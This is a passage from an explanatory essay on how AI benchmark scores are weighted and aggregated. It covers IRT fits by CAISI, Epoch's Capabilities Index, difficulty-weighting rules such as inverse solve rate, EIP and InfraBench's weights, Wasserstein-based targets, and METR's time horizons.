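The weights replace the number correct with the mean of the five domain means. If every model had attempted every task, CAISI's method would rank the models by that mean, and hard tasks would again earn no extra credit. For given abilities, the weights do not affect a task's estimated difficulty, because every term that contains that difficulty has the same weight. But $\ell_w$ is no longer the logarithm of the probability of the data, so the standard formula for the error of an estimate doesn't apply, and the error bars must be computed another way, such as by resampling.

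Weighting benchmarks equally gives each task more weight if its benchmark has fewer tasks. Among the nine benchmarks for which CAISI published DeepSeek's results, one question from a 30-question mathematics competition counts about as much as 11 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The older benchmarks in the fit change the exact ratio.

Averaging the published percentages in the way the weights imply shows what IRT adds.

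| Domain | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 71.0% | 46.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Software engineering | 79.5% | 69.5% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| Natural sciences | 87.5% | 81.5% | 82.0% | 80.5% |
| Abstract reasoning | 79.0% | 63.0% | 46.0% | no result |
| Mathematics | 98.3% | 93.7% | 96.3% | 91.7% |
| **Mean of available domains** | **83.1%** | **70.7%** | **63.1%** | **65.3%** |
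| **CAISI's 1PL score** | **1260** | **999** | **800** | **749** |

GPT-5.4 mini has a higher simple mean than DeepSeek only because technical problems left it without a result in abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek scored 46%. In each of the four domains that both models completed, DeepSeek scored at least as high. The 1PL fit ranks DeepSeek higher, as it should, although the two 95% confidence intervals overlap.

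### How far behind DeepSeek was

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted this disagreement when it reported CAISI's finding.

The two sides used different benchmarks. CAISI committed to its set before seeing the results, and two of its tests, ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles and a programming benchmark called PortBench, are not public. Developers can't easily train on such tests, so CAISI's set is the more trustworthy check on DeepSeek's claims.

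The size of the lag still depends on the weights. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning each have a single benchmark in the published table, and together they make up 40% of the weighted score. DeepSeek trails badly on both, and CAISI had to estimate its cybersecurity result from a subset of the tasks. DeepSeek's mean is 7.7 points below Claude Opus 4.6's over all five domains, but 2.4 points below when those two are excluded. A reader who cares mainly about science and mathematics could reasonably conclude that DeepSeek was only a few months behind, without disputing any of CAISI's measurements.

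In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that another Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That is a lag of about six months, so a lag of eight months does not mean that Chinese models are losing ground. The comparison is rough because the July results include no benchmark for abstract reasoning. All five models that CAISI compared in July scored at least 95% on each of the three mathematics competitions, so mathematics can barely distinguish them, whatever its weight.

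### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes another widely used scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses scores on whole benchmarks because results for individual items are often unavailable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, so a simple average would mostly reflect which benchmarks each model was tested on.

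Epoch AI gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\mu_{m,b} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ stands for how capable the model is, $D_b$ for how hard the benchmark is, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how fast scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This is the 2PL formula with a benchmark in place of an item. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show what the slope does. WeirdML tests machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract puzzles.

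| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A benchmark's slope partly reflects how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a model that improves slightly can suddenly solve most of them, so its score rises steeply. If they range from trivial to nearly impossible, the score climbs slowly. A shallow slope therefore doesn't suggest a poor benchmark the way low discrimination can suggest a poor item.

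The formula does not determine the scale. Its predictions stay the same if the same amount is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and the slopes are halved. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Real scores scatter around the expected ones, and Epoch describes the scatter with a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1:

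$$\text{score}_{m,b} \sim \text{Beta}\big(\mu_{m,b}\,\kappa_b,\ (1 - \mu_{m,b})\,\kappa_b\big), \qquad \kappa_b = \frac{1 - 4\sigma_b^2}{4\sigma_b^2}.$$

The fit estimates a separate noise parameter $\sigma_b$ for each benchmark. This parameter is the standard deviation for a model whose expected score is 50%, and the standard deviation shrinks towards zero as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

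These choices determine how much each benchmark counts. At the same expected score and noise level, the information a score gives about capability grows with the square of the benchmark's slope. For a model with an estimated capability near 145, one ARC-AGI score would therefore count about seven times as much as one WeirdML score if the two benchmarks were equally noisy.

Epoch AI also says that performance on harder benchmarks is more informative about general capability. This is usually true for the strongest models, because they score near the ceiling on easier benchmarks. But difficulty alone doesn't make a benchmark informative, since one on which every model scores close to zero provides as little information about them as one on which they all score close to 100%.

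On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the previous best was GPT-6 Astra's 169. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gap corresponds to roughly four months of progress. On a benchmark where Astra scored 50%, the formula predicts 74% for Fable 5.2 if the slope is 0.21 and 60% if it is 0.08.

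A model's score can change even when the model doesn't, because each new result alters the joint fit. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*. Astra rose by a similar amount, so comparisons within one edition of the index are safer than those across editions.

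In November, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) introduced the current fitting method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model's capability. Epoch can now attach probabilities to comparisons, and it gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

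Perfect scores are a weak point. The Beta distribution excludes 0 and 1, so Epoch replaces them with 0.001 and 0.999. The likelihood depends on the logarithm of a score's odds, which is 6.9 for 0.999 but would be 9.2 for 0.9999. On a test with 30 questions, 29 correct answers give log odds of 3.4 and 30 give 6.9, a value set entirely by the choice of cut-off. Tim H raised this problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026), within two weeks of the change.

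Epoch describes the scale as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that the intervals come from modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ. The objection is correct, because one could stretch the upper half of the scale, reshape the curves to match, and predict exactly the same benchmark scores. The data alone therefore can't show that two jumps are equal. Stretching the scale would keep the models in the same order, but it could change whether progress appears to have sped up or slowed down.

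*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* concedes that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight. This flaw also follows from the likelihood, which has one term per model for each benchmark, however many questions the benchmark contains. If a model does unusually well on a benchmark, perhaps because its developer trained it on similar tasks, it will do unusually well on both halves, but the fit would treat the two scores as independent evidence.

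The present method estimates each benchmark's noise separately, but this would not correct the problem. Cutting a benchmark from 1,000 questions to 500 raises the sampling error at a score of 50% only from 1.6 points to 2.2, which makes little difference if other noise amounts to ten points. CAISI's scheme has a milder version of the same flaw. If CAISI split PortBench in two, the two halves would together make up two thirds of the software domain instead of half, but the domain would still count for a fifth of the total.

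## The case for giving harder items more credit

Item response theory in its simplest form gives Model B no extra credit for solving two items that nine out of ten models fail. Some benchmark developers think B should get extra credit. They argue that nearly every competent model can solve one more routine item, so doing so is weak evidence about any of them. Solving an item that most models fail points to a capability that the others lack, and counting all items equally hides this difference.

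Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, object to scores in which one arithmetic fact counts as much as a many-step calculus derivation. *InfraBench* gives a more practical argument. Agents on that benchmark passed 91.5% of the checks on whether a repair worked and 80.9% of those on whether it survived a restart, but only 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. About two thirds of these results concern whether the repair worked, so with equal weights an agent could score well while leaving the same jobs undone every time.

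### Inverse solve-rate weighting

Hariri and colleagues write this rule out for tests with repeated attempts, and cite work by Gotou and colleagues from 2020 as an earlier source. With $M$ models and $N$ attempts per question, the solve rate of question $j$ is

$$p_j = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{N} y_{mjt},$$

where $y_{mjt}$ is 1 if model $m$ answers question $j$ correctly on attempt $t$. The question's weight is

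$$w_j \propto \frac{1}{\text{clip}(p_j,\ \epsilon,\ 1-\epsilon)},$$

scaled so that all the weights add up to 1. The clip function raises any solve rate below a small number $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, and lowers any above $1-\epsilon$ to $1-\epsilon$. Without it, a question that nobody solved would have an infinite weight. A model's score is the weighted average of its success rates on the questions.

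One way to picture the rule is that every item carries a prize of the same size, which its solvers share. In a pool of 20 models, 18 solve item 1 and each gets an eighteenth of the prize, while the two that solve item 9 get half each, or nine times as much. The pool's average score then has a simple form:

$$\frac{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}{\sum_j w_j} = \frac{n}{\sum_j 1/p_j}.$$

This is the harmonic mean of the solve rates, and one very small solve rate can pull it down. For the ten items it is 33%, compared with a mean raw accuracy of 66%. If item 10 had a solve rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the harmonic mean would fall to 8%.

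Under these weights, B would still beat A by 51% to 35% if it had solved only one of the two hard items. Solving item 9 alone earns more credit than A got for solving items 6, 7 and 8 combined, so one lucky answer could decide the comparison.

On HMMT'25, the hardest of the four mathematics competitions Hariri and colleagues used, the ranking under inverse weights had a Kendall's tau of 0.81 with the ranking by accuracy, so about 18 of the 190 pairs of models changed order. When the researchers pooled all 120 questions, the tau for inverse weighting was at least 0.85, as one would expect on a longer test.

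Difficulty weights can make a score less noisy. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of whether language models state false facts, weights its questions by their estimated difficulty. Over ten runs of each of 25 models, weighting reduced the typical spread between runs from 2.57 percentage points to 2.45, while mean accuracy stayed at about 45%. *KGHaluBench* attributes the reduction to the weights offsetting differences in how well known the subjects of the questions are. The gain is small, and it depends on correcting for which questions each run happens to contain, so it disappears when every model answers the same fixed set.

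### InfraBench's limited weights

InfraBench's rule, $w = (1-p) + 0.1$, caps the weight of any one check at 1.1. As the pass rate $p$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, an inverse weight, $1/p$, grows from 10 to 100, but InfraBench's weight grows only from 1.0 to 1.09. The added 0.1 gives some credit for routine work, even on checks that every attempt passes.

In the developers' example, an agent that misses only the hardest of eight checks scores about 0.53. That score fits a task on which nobody passed the eighth check and the other seven had an average pass rate of 92%. The seven would then weigh an average of 0.18 each, or 1.26 together, and the eighth would weigh 1.1, so the score is 1.26 divided by 2.36. The agent could not score below 0.39, however easy the other seven checks were.

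A real case comes from a computing centre where a rebuilt server no longer matched its entry in a registry, which blocked users from their data. The agent had to restore access and then close the incident by removing a marker. Strong attempts passed 14 of the task's 15 checks but left the marker in place, and only one of 54 attempts removed it. Those strong attempts score about 0.50 under the weights, compared with 0.93 if each check counted equally. (Fourteen checks with the minimum weight would still give 0.56, so some of the 15 presumably don't count towards the score. The rule does exclude checks that are only informational.)

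The weights apply only within a task. InfraBench's headline score gives each of its 12 tasks the same weight, so restoring power to a server, which every configuration completed perfectly, counts as much as setting up a distributed storage system, which only one configuration completed perfectly in all three attempts. Two tasks each have a single pass-or-fail result and no weights.

### Empirical Interaction Propagation

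Both of these rules count every failure equally when measuring difficulty. Zhang and colleagues think a failure by a strong model should raise an item's difficulty more than a failure by a weak one. But one can't tell which models are strong without knowing which items are hard, so their method, Empirical Interaction Propagation (EIP, first called RankLLM), estimates the two together. It borrows from PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, in which a page scores highly if other high-scoring pages link to it.

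EIP gives each item a difficulty score $d_j$ and each model a competency score $c_m$, and updates them in turn:

$$d_j \leftarrow \alpha \sum_{m \text{ fails } j} \frac{c_m}{F_m} + \frac{1-\alpha}{n}, \qquad c_m \leftarrow \alpha \sum_{j \text{ solved by } m} \frac{d_j}{S_j} + \frac{1-\alpha}{M}.$$

Here $F_m$ is the number of items that model $m$ fails, and $S_j$ is the number of models that solve item $j$. Each model's competency is divided among the items it fails, and each item's new difficulty is then divided among the models that solve it. The constant $\alpha$, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.85, mixes in a small equal share for every model and item. This guarantees that the scores converge to a unique solution, which took about nine rounds on their data.

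A strong model's failure can add more to a question's difficulty than several weaker models' failures combined. Fifteen models got one question in the data wrong, and GPT-4o accounted for 33% of the difficulty that those failures gave it. The seven weakest of the 15 together accounted for 19%. GPT-4o's share was larger because it had a high competency score and comparatively few failures to divide that score among.

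The last term in the second equation is the same for every model, so EIP ranks models by a weighted count of correct answers, in which item $j$ has weight $d_j/S_j$. Inverse solve-rate weighting gives every item the same total credit, divided equally among the models that solve it. EIP divides credit in the same way but gives harder items a larger total, so difficulty enters the weight twice.

Zhang and colleagues applied EIP to the results of 30 models, most from 2024, on 35,550 questions from six benchmarks. The average model moved 1.6 places from its accuracy ranking, and none moved more than four. In the most striking change, one small model, Qwen2-0.5B (20% accuracy), overtook another, DeepSeek-Chat-Lite (30%), because it solved 5.5% of the hard questions and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite solved only 2.4%.

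This result is at least as much evidence against the method as for it. Well over half of the 35,550 questions are multiple choice, and random guessing on a ten-option question succeeds 10% of the time. A model with half a billion parameters may simply have guessed a few more hard answers correctly. EIP gives such correct guesses the most weight, whereas the three-parameter IRT model gives them almost none.

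#### Agreement with human judgement

To check the difficulty scores, Zhang and colleagues asked 20 people, including two of the paper's authors, which question was harder in each of 70 pairs. EIP matched the majority's answer on 90% of the pairs. A simple count of the models that failed each question matched it on 62.9%, and three versions of IRT matched it on 50% to 53%. EIP's advantage over the simple count was smaller when measured against individual raters' answers, averaging 9.3 percentage points.

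The comparison with IRT looks unreliable. When every model has answered every question, 1PL orders questions by the number of models that failed them. Its result should therefore match the simple count's except where questions tie, yet the two differ by 13 points. Either the handling of ties mattered a great deal or the IRT fit had not converged. EIP's advantage over the simple count is better evidence that considering which models failed a question helps to identify questions that people find hard, but it does not establish how much more credit those questions should get.

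### The ten items under each rule

EIP needs the full response matrix, which the ten-item example doesn't have. For a rough comparison, suppose the pool's members are equally competent and each has the average number of failures, 3.4. An item's difficulty score is then $0.25(1-p) + 0.015$, and its weight is proportional to that score divided by $p$.

| Rule | Weight of a hard item relative to an easy one | A | B | Effective number of items |
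|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| InfraBench's rule | 5 | 55% | 68% | 6.5 |
| Inverse solve rate | 9 | 35% | 83% | 4.4 |
| EIP, equally competent pool | 54 | 15% | 89% | 2.7 |

All three difficulty-based rules put B ahead. If B had solved only one of the two hard items, it would score 45% under InfraBench's rule and fall behind A again, but the other two rules would still put it ahead. With EIP's weights, the two hard items make up 85% of the possible score, so the other eight have little influence.

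### When a few tasks decide the score

A scoring rule can concentrate on a few tasks without rewarding difficulty at all. SWE-fficiency, the code-optimization benchmark that uses a harmonic mean, is an example. It divides the speedup from a model's patch by the speedup from an expert's reference patch, which gives each task a ratio $r_j$ that is 1 when the model matches the expert. It raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001 before averaging:

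$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_j 1/\max(r_j,\ 0.001)}.$$

Suppose a model matches the expert on 99 of 100 tasks and fails the last one so badly that its ratio is at the floor. The 99 successes add 99 to the denominator and the failure adds 1,000, so the score falls from 1 to 100/1,099, or about 0.09. Even if the other 99 patches were infinitely fast, the score would be only 0.1.

One failure does less harm among SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks, but it can still lower a score noticeably. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.225, with a ratio of 0.00134 on its worst task. Matching the expert on that task would have raised its score to 0.339. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* tested a milder penalty by raising the floor to 0.5, so the worst possible failure adds 2 to the denominator instead of 1,000. Six of the eight models changed rank, with Claude Opus 4.5 dropping from first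 to third and Claude Opus 4.6 rising from third to first.

The audit accepts that a harsh penalty can be reasonable, and for some users it clearly is. A company that applies patches automatically may care more about avoiding one disastrous slowdown than about the typical speedup. But this rule penalizes a model's worst results, whichever items they occur on, and gives no extra credit for succeeding where other models fail. On pass-or-fail items it would rank models exactly as raw accuracy does, because every failure would receive the same penalty. It gives A about 0.005 and B about 0.003.

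### Whether a hard success is better evidence

Critics say difficulty weights express a value judgement and have no measurement model behind them. The ten-item example lets us test the claim that a rare success is stronger evidence of capability. Take two models that follow 1PL, a weaker one with ability 0 and a stronger one with ability 2.2. The weaker model has a 90% chance of solving an easy item and a 10% chance of solving a hard one, while the stronger model's chances are 99% and 50%. Dividing one model's chance of a result by the other's shows how strongly that result favours one model over the other.

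| | Success favours the stronger model by | Failure favours the weaker model by | Success instead of failure changes the odds by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy item | 1.1 to 1 | 8.2 to 1 | 9 |
| Hard item | 5.0 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 9 |

A success on a hard item is much stronger evidence of high ability than a success on an easy one. But failing an easy item is much stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, so the last column, which determines an item's weight, is the same for both. The argument for extra credit is correct about successes but leaves out failures, such as B's on item 6.

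Hard items would deserve more weight as evidence if they also discriminated better, as 2PL allows. Developers could check whether they do, but the arguments for these rules rest on difficulty itself. Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation with five invented models and 100 questions, and only EIP recovered the true order. Two of the models had solved 85 questions each, and the researchers had defined the one with five hard successes as better than the one with four. The simulation therefore confirms that EIP ranks models the way the researchers prefer, but it can't show that their preference is right.

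The best reply is that a score can reflect what users value instead of measuring ability. A company whose current system already handles routine repairs gains little from another that does the same, and may reasonably pay more for one that also finishes the rare jobs. Equal weights also express a value judgement, that all items matter equally.

I find this convincing as a defence of unequal weights, but less so as a defence of weights taken from solve rates.

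Removing the marker in InfraBench's server task, for example, takes no great skill, but agents mostly neglected to do it. Based on that low pass rate alone, the rule makes removing the marker worth about as much as everything else in the task, including giving users their data back. An operator might agree with that weight, but it was set without consulting one.

### Changing pools and unsolved items

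Weights from solve rates also depend on the calibration pool, as InfraBench's developers acknowledge. They calculated the weights once and froze them so that new entrants don't alter published scores, and they promise to announce any recalculation as a new version. Zhang and colleagues tested the stability of EIP's ranking by removing half of the 30 models at random, and the ranking of the rest had a correlation of 0.99 with the original. Adding an imaginary model with 99% accuracy moved no other model by more than two places.

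These tests are reassuring about small changes, but a new generation adds many strong models at once. EIP's first equation also breaks down for a model that solves every item, because $F_m$ is zero and the model has no failures among which to divide its competency. None of the 30 models had a perfect score, but some current models might on an older benchmark.

An item that no model in the pool solves can't separate those models, whatever its weight. But its weight lowers every score and determines how much the first model to solve it will gain. Suppose the ten-item test had an eleventh item that no model solved. With inverse weights and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that item would weigh 100, and A and B would drop to 8% and 20%. If the weights were frozen, a newcomer that solved only the eleventh item would score 77%. Under InfraBench's rule, the item would weigh 1.1, and the same newcomer would score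 20%, well behind A's 44% and B's 55%.

EIP excludes items that every model or no model solves, which made up about 2% of Zhang and colleagues' questions. Defenders of extra credit can reply that unsolved items leave a benchmark room to measure future progress, and that each can re-enter the calculation as soon as one model solves it. But that model then receives the item's entire difficulty score, even if its answer only happened to match a faulty answer key.

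## The case for choosing the mix of difficulty in advance

Sun and colleagues would base the weights on the purpose of the evaluation, not on results from a calibration pool. They hold that no weighting is right until someone specifies which levels of difficulty matter and how much. A company with a backlog of routine repairs cares mostly about easy items, while a government watching for dangerous capabilities may care only about the hardest ones. Counting every item equally is also a choice of weights, because it accepts the test developers' mix of difficulty.

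The ten-item example has six easy items, two medium ones and two hard ones, so raw accuracy gives the three levels 60%, 20% and 20% of the weight. Someone who wants a different mix can choose a target share for each level and divide it among the items there:

$$w_j = \frac{\text{target share of item } j\text{'s level}}{\text{number of items at that level}}.$$

| Target mix (easy, medium, hard) | A | B | Effective number of items |
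|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% (the benchmark as it stands) | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| 90%, 10%, 0% | 100% | 75% | 7.1 |
| One third each | 67% | 61% | 7.7 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 40% | 77% | 4.8 |

B scores higher whenever the hard share exceeds the medium share plus a sixth of the easy share. Unlike inverse solve-rate weights, these shares don't change when new models join the leaderboard. They still make the score noisier, and they can't help at a difficulty level where the benchmark has no items. Writing more items at the levels that matter solves both problems but costs more.

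### How far a benchmark can mislead

Sun and colleagues place each item at a difficulty $z$ between 0 and 1. Let $s(z)$ be a model's success rate on items of difficulty $z$. The benchmark score is the average of $s(z)$ over the items, and the target score is the average over a target distribution $\mu$, which describes the mix that the user cares about:

$$S_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(z_j), \qquad S_\mu = \int_0^1 s(z)\, d\mu(z).$$

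For two models, write $\Delta(z)$ for the lead of one over the other at difficulty $z$, $D_B$ for its lead on the benchmark and $D_\mu$ for its lead under the target. Sun and colleagues prove that

$$|D_B - D_\mu| \le L \cdot W_1.$$

$L$ limits how fast the lead can change with difficulty. If $L$ is 2, moving a tenth of the way along the scale changes the lead by at most 20 percentage points. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the benchmark's distribution of difficulty and the target. If the benchmark's distribution were a pile of earth to be reshaped into the target, $W_1$ would be the smallest possible total of earth moved multiplied by how far it travels. On a single axis, it equals the area between the two cumulative curves, which show the share of items at or below each difficulty.

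In the example, the easy, medium and hard items sit at difficulties 0, 0.5 and 1, and the target gives each level one third of the weight. The easy level then has 27 percentage points more weight than the target. Moving half of that surplus to the medium level, a distance of 0.5, and half to the hard level, a distance of 1, gives a $W_1$ of 0.2. A's lead drops from 100 points on the medium items to −100 on the hard ones. Counting 100 points as 1, this is a change of 2 over a distance of 0.5, so $L$ is at least 4. The theorem's bound on the difference between the two leads is therefore at least 80 points, but the actual difference is 4.4 points, since A leads by 10 on the benchmark and by 5.6 under the target.

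The bound is loose because it covers the worst case. It also implies that the benchmark and the target rank two models in the same order whenever one model's lead on the target is larger than $L \cdot W_1$. This guarantee is useless for A and B, but it can be useful for two models whose success rates differ by a similar amount at every difficulty.

The theorem is in some tension with how Sun and colleagues measure difficulty. They use 1PL, in which the model with the higher ability has the better chance on every item. If 1PL described the models exactly, a different mix could shrink or widen a lead but never reverse it. Reversals require a model like B, whose results 1PL fits badly. This doesn't invalidate the approach, because 1PL difficulties can still put items in a sensible order when individual models depart from the formula. But a large Wasserstein distance is a warning about rankings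 only if some models' curves cross.

### A uniform target as the default

When nobody knows which difficulties matter, as is often the case, the paper recommends a uniform target, which spreads the weight evenly over the scale. It supports this with a worst-case argument. Suppose one model leads another by 10 points on average over the whole scale, but nobody knows where the lead lies. The model might lead by 100 points on the harder half and trail by 80 on the easier half. A tester who put 80% of the weight on the easier half would then measure it as 44 points behind. Only the uniform target guarantees a measured lead of 10 points wherever the lead lies.

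Sun and colleagues then measured how far 25 popular benchmarks are from a uniform spread of difficulty. For most, they estimated difficulty from the results of 12 language models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. For the benchmarks that test agents, they used published results from 15 to 66 models. They rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1. Ten of the 25 were at least 0.10 from uniform, meaning that their items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the range to be spread evenly.

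| Benchmark | Items | Distance from uniform | Largest gap | Five largest gaps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.175 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research results) | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 | 0.363 |

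Adding items evidently doesn't even out the mix of difficulty, since ScienceQA is the largest of the 25 benchmarks and its mix is the furthest from uniform. The paper accepts an uneven mix if it suits the test's purpose. For example, an exam meant to decide who passes should have most of its items near the pass mark. The paper objects to leaderboards that have no stated purpose and whose readers take the scores as neutral.

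### Uniform on which scale?

The default's weakness is that "uniform" has no meaning until someone chooses a scale for difficulty. Suppose the easy items in the example take a person 1 minute, the medium ones 10 minutes and the hard ones 100 minutes. On a logarithmic scale of time, the three levels are evenly spaced, and a uniform target puts half its weight on items that take longer than 10 minutes. On a scale of plain minutes, a uniform target puts 91% of its weight on those items. If A's lead changes linearly between the three levels on the logarithmic scale, the same answers make A the winner by 29 points under the first target and B the winner by 26 points under the second.

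The worst-case argument gives no reason to prefer one scale over another, because it starts from the average lead over the scale, which already gives equal weight to equal lengths. Anyone who stretched the upper half of the scale could repeat the proof and get a uniform target on the stretched scale. Sun and colleagues say only that the uniform target is a principled default, and even that holds only if there is a reason to prefer one scale.

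Their scale uses units of 1PL difficulty, where equal steps multiply the odds of failure by equal amounts. That is a reasonable convention, but rescaling the difficulties to between 0 and 1 is a second convention, and it lets one extreme item change the result a lot. If a benchmark has evenly spaced items, with the easiest at 0 and the hardest at 1, adding one item hard enough to double the range pushes all the others into the lower half of the scale. The distance from uniform then rises from 0 to 0.25, which is more than for any of the 25 benchmarks. The cut-off of 0.10 is therefore best used as a prompt to look at the distribution.

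The objection doesn't apply to a target that comes from real work. If a company's records show that 70% of its repair jobs resemble the easy items, redrawing the difficulty axis changes the Wasserstein distance but not that share or the target score. The practical obstacle is that somebody has to collect the records and match the jobs to items.

### Gaps between the items

A benchmark can also miss progress altogether at difficulties where it has no items. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves over a stretch of the difficulty scale no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring items, then in the worst case no number of repeated runs will reveal the improvement. Enough runs will always reveal an improvement over a wider stretch.

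AIME24, a set of 30 competition questions that many developers use to monitor training, has a largest gap of 0.179, and its five largest gaps cover half the scale. Some of this is unavoidable with so few questions, because 30 items scattered at random would leave a largest gap of about 0.13 on average. HumanEval is more surprising because its largest gap is five times the roughly 0.03 expected for 164 items.

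It is less clear how much harm the gaps do. The worst case requires an improvement that stops exactly at the edges of a gap, but training that helps a model with problems of one difficulty usually helps somewhat with slightly easier or harder ones. The theorem describes what a benchmark could miss, but the paper doesn't show a training run in which this happened.

The researchers built BenchFill, a program that fills gaps by having a language model rewrite existing items to make them easier or harder. It finds the items closest in difficulty to the middle of a gap, asks for several variants of each, estimates the variants' difficulty by running the original pool of models on them, and repeats the process with the best ones. People check the final items. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by between 21% and 39%, with an average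 of 33%, compared with 35% for three perfectly placed items.

Adding questions to fill a gap in difficulty also changes the mix. The researchers expanded AIME24 from 30 questions to 50, so with equal weights the new questions make up 40% of the score. A model's score can change for that reason alone, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

### Success as a curve over difficulty

A tester can publish $s(z)$ itself instead of choosing a target, and let readers apply whatever mix they like. METR, a non-profit research organisation that evaluates AI models, does something close to this. It measures an item's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, which doesn't depend on any pool of models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its headline figure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that a model has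 a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work, and the model's own working time is usually shorter. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR starts by paying specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. Each model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. In a technical note from March, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results. The chance that a model succeeds on task $j$, which takes a person time $t_j$, is

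$$P_j = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t_j)\big).$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For each model, METR chooses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the model's results most probable. The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if $\beta$ is 1 and a tenth if $\beta$ is 0.6.

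Many of the tasks are similar, so a model that solves one will probably solve others like it. METR groups about 230 tasks into about 80 families and gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of the size of its family. A task alone in its family has a weight of 1. In a family of 20, each task has a weight of 0.22 and the whole family has a weight of 4.5. This is a compromise between counting every task equally, which would give that family a weight of 20, and counting every family equally, which would give it a weight of 1. To calculate error bars, METR draws random samples of families, of tasks within them and of attempts at each task, and repeats the fit for each sample.

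If all models had the same slope $\beta$ and attempted every task, this method would rank them by their weighted share of successes, for the same reason that 1PL does. A success on a ten-hour task would count no more than a success on a ten-minute task from a family of the same size. The time horizon would be a weighted accuracy expressed in hours, which most readers find easier to interpret. METR found that a shared slope predicted results on new task families better than separate slopes did.

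If each model gets its own slope, a model's score can fall when it does strictly better. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon rose, as it should, almost doubling to more than 2 hours. The fall in the 50% horizon violates the dominance principle, which raw accuracy and every other set of positive weights satisfy. This is a good reason to prefer a shared slope.

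### Whether equal steps in time are equal steps in difficulty

METR's chart of horizons against release dates has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested whether that is justified in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks, using item response theory to estimate how difficult each task was for AI. They modelled difficulty as a flexible curve in the time humans take, where METR assumes a straight line. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. The rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than the rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

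Their curve predicted results on unseen task families better than the straight line did on all 12 measures they tried. It mostly changed the estimates for older models, those with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The straight line works reasonably well for recent models, but it may not hold beyond the longest tasks in the data.

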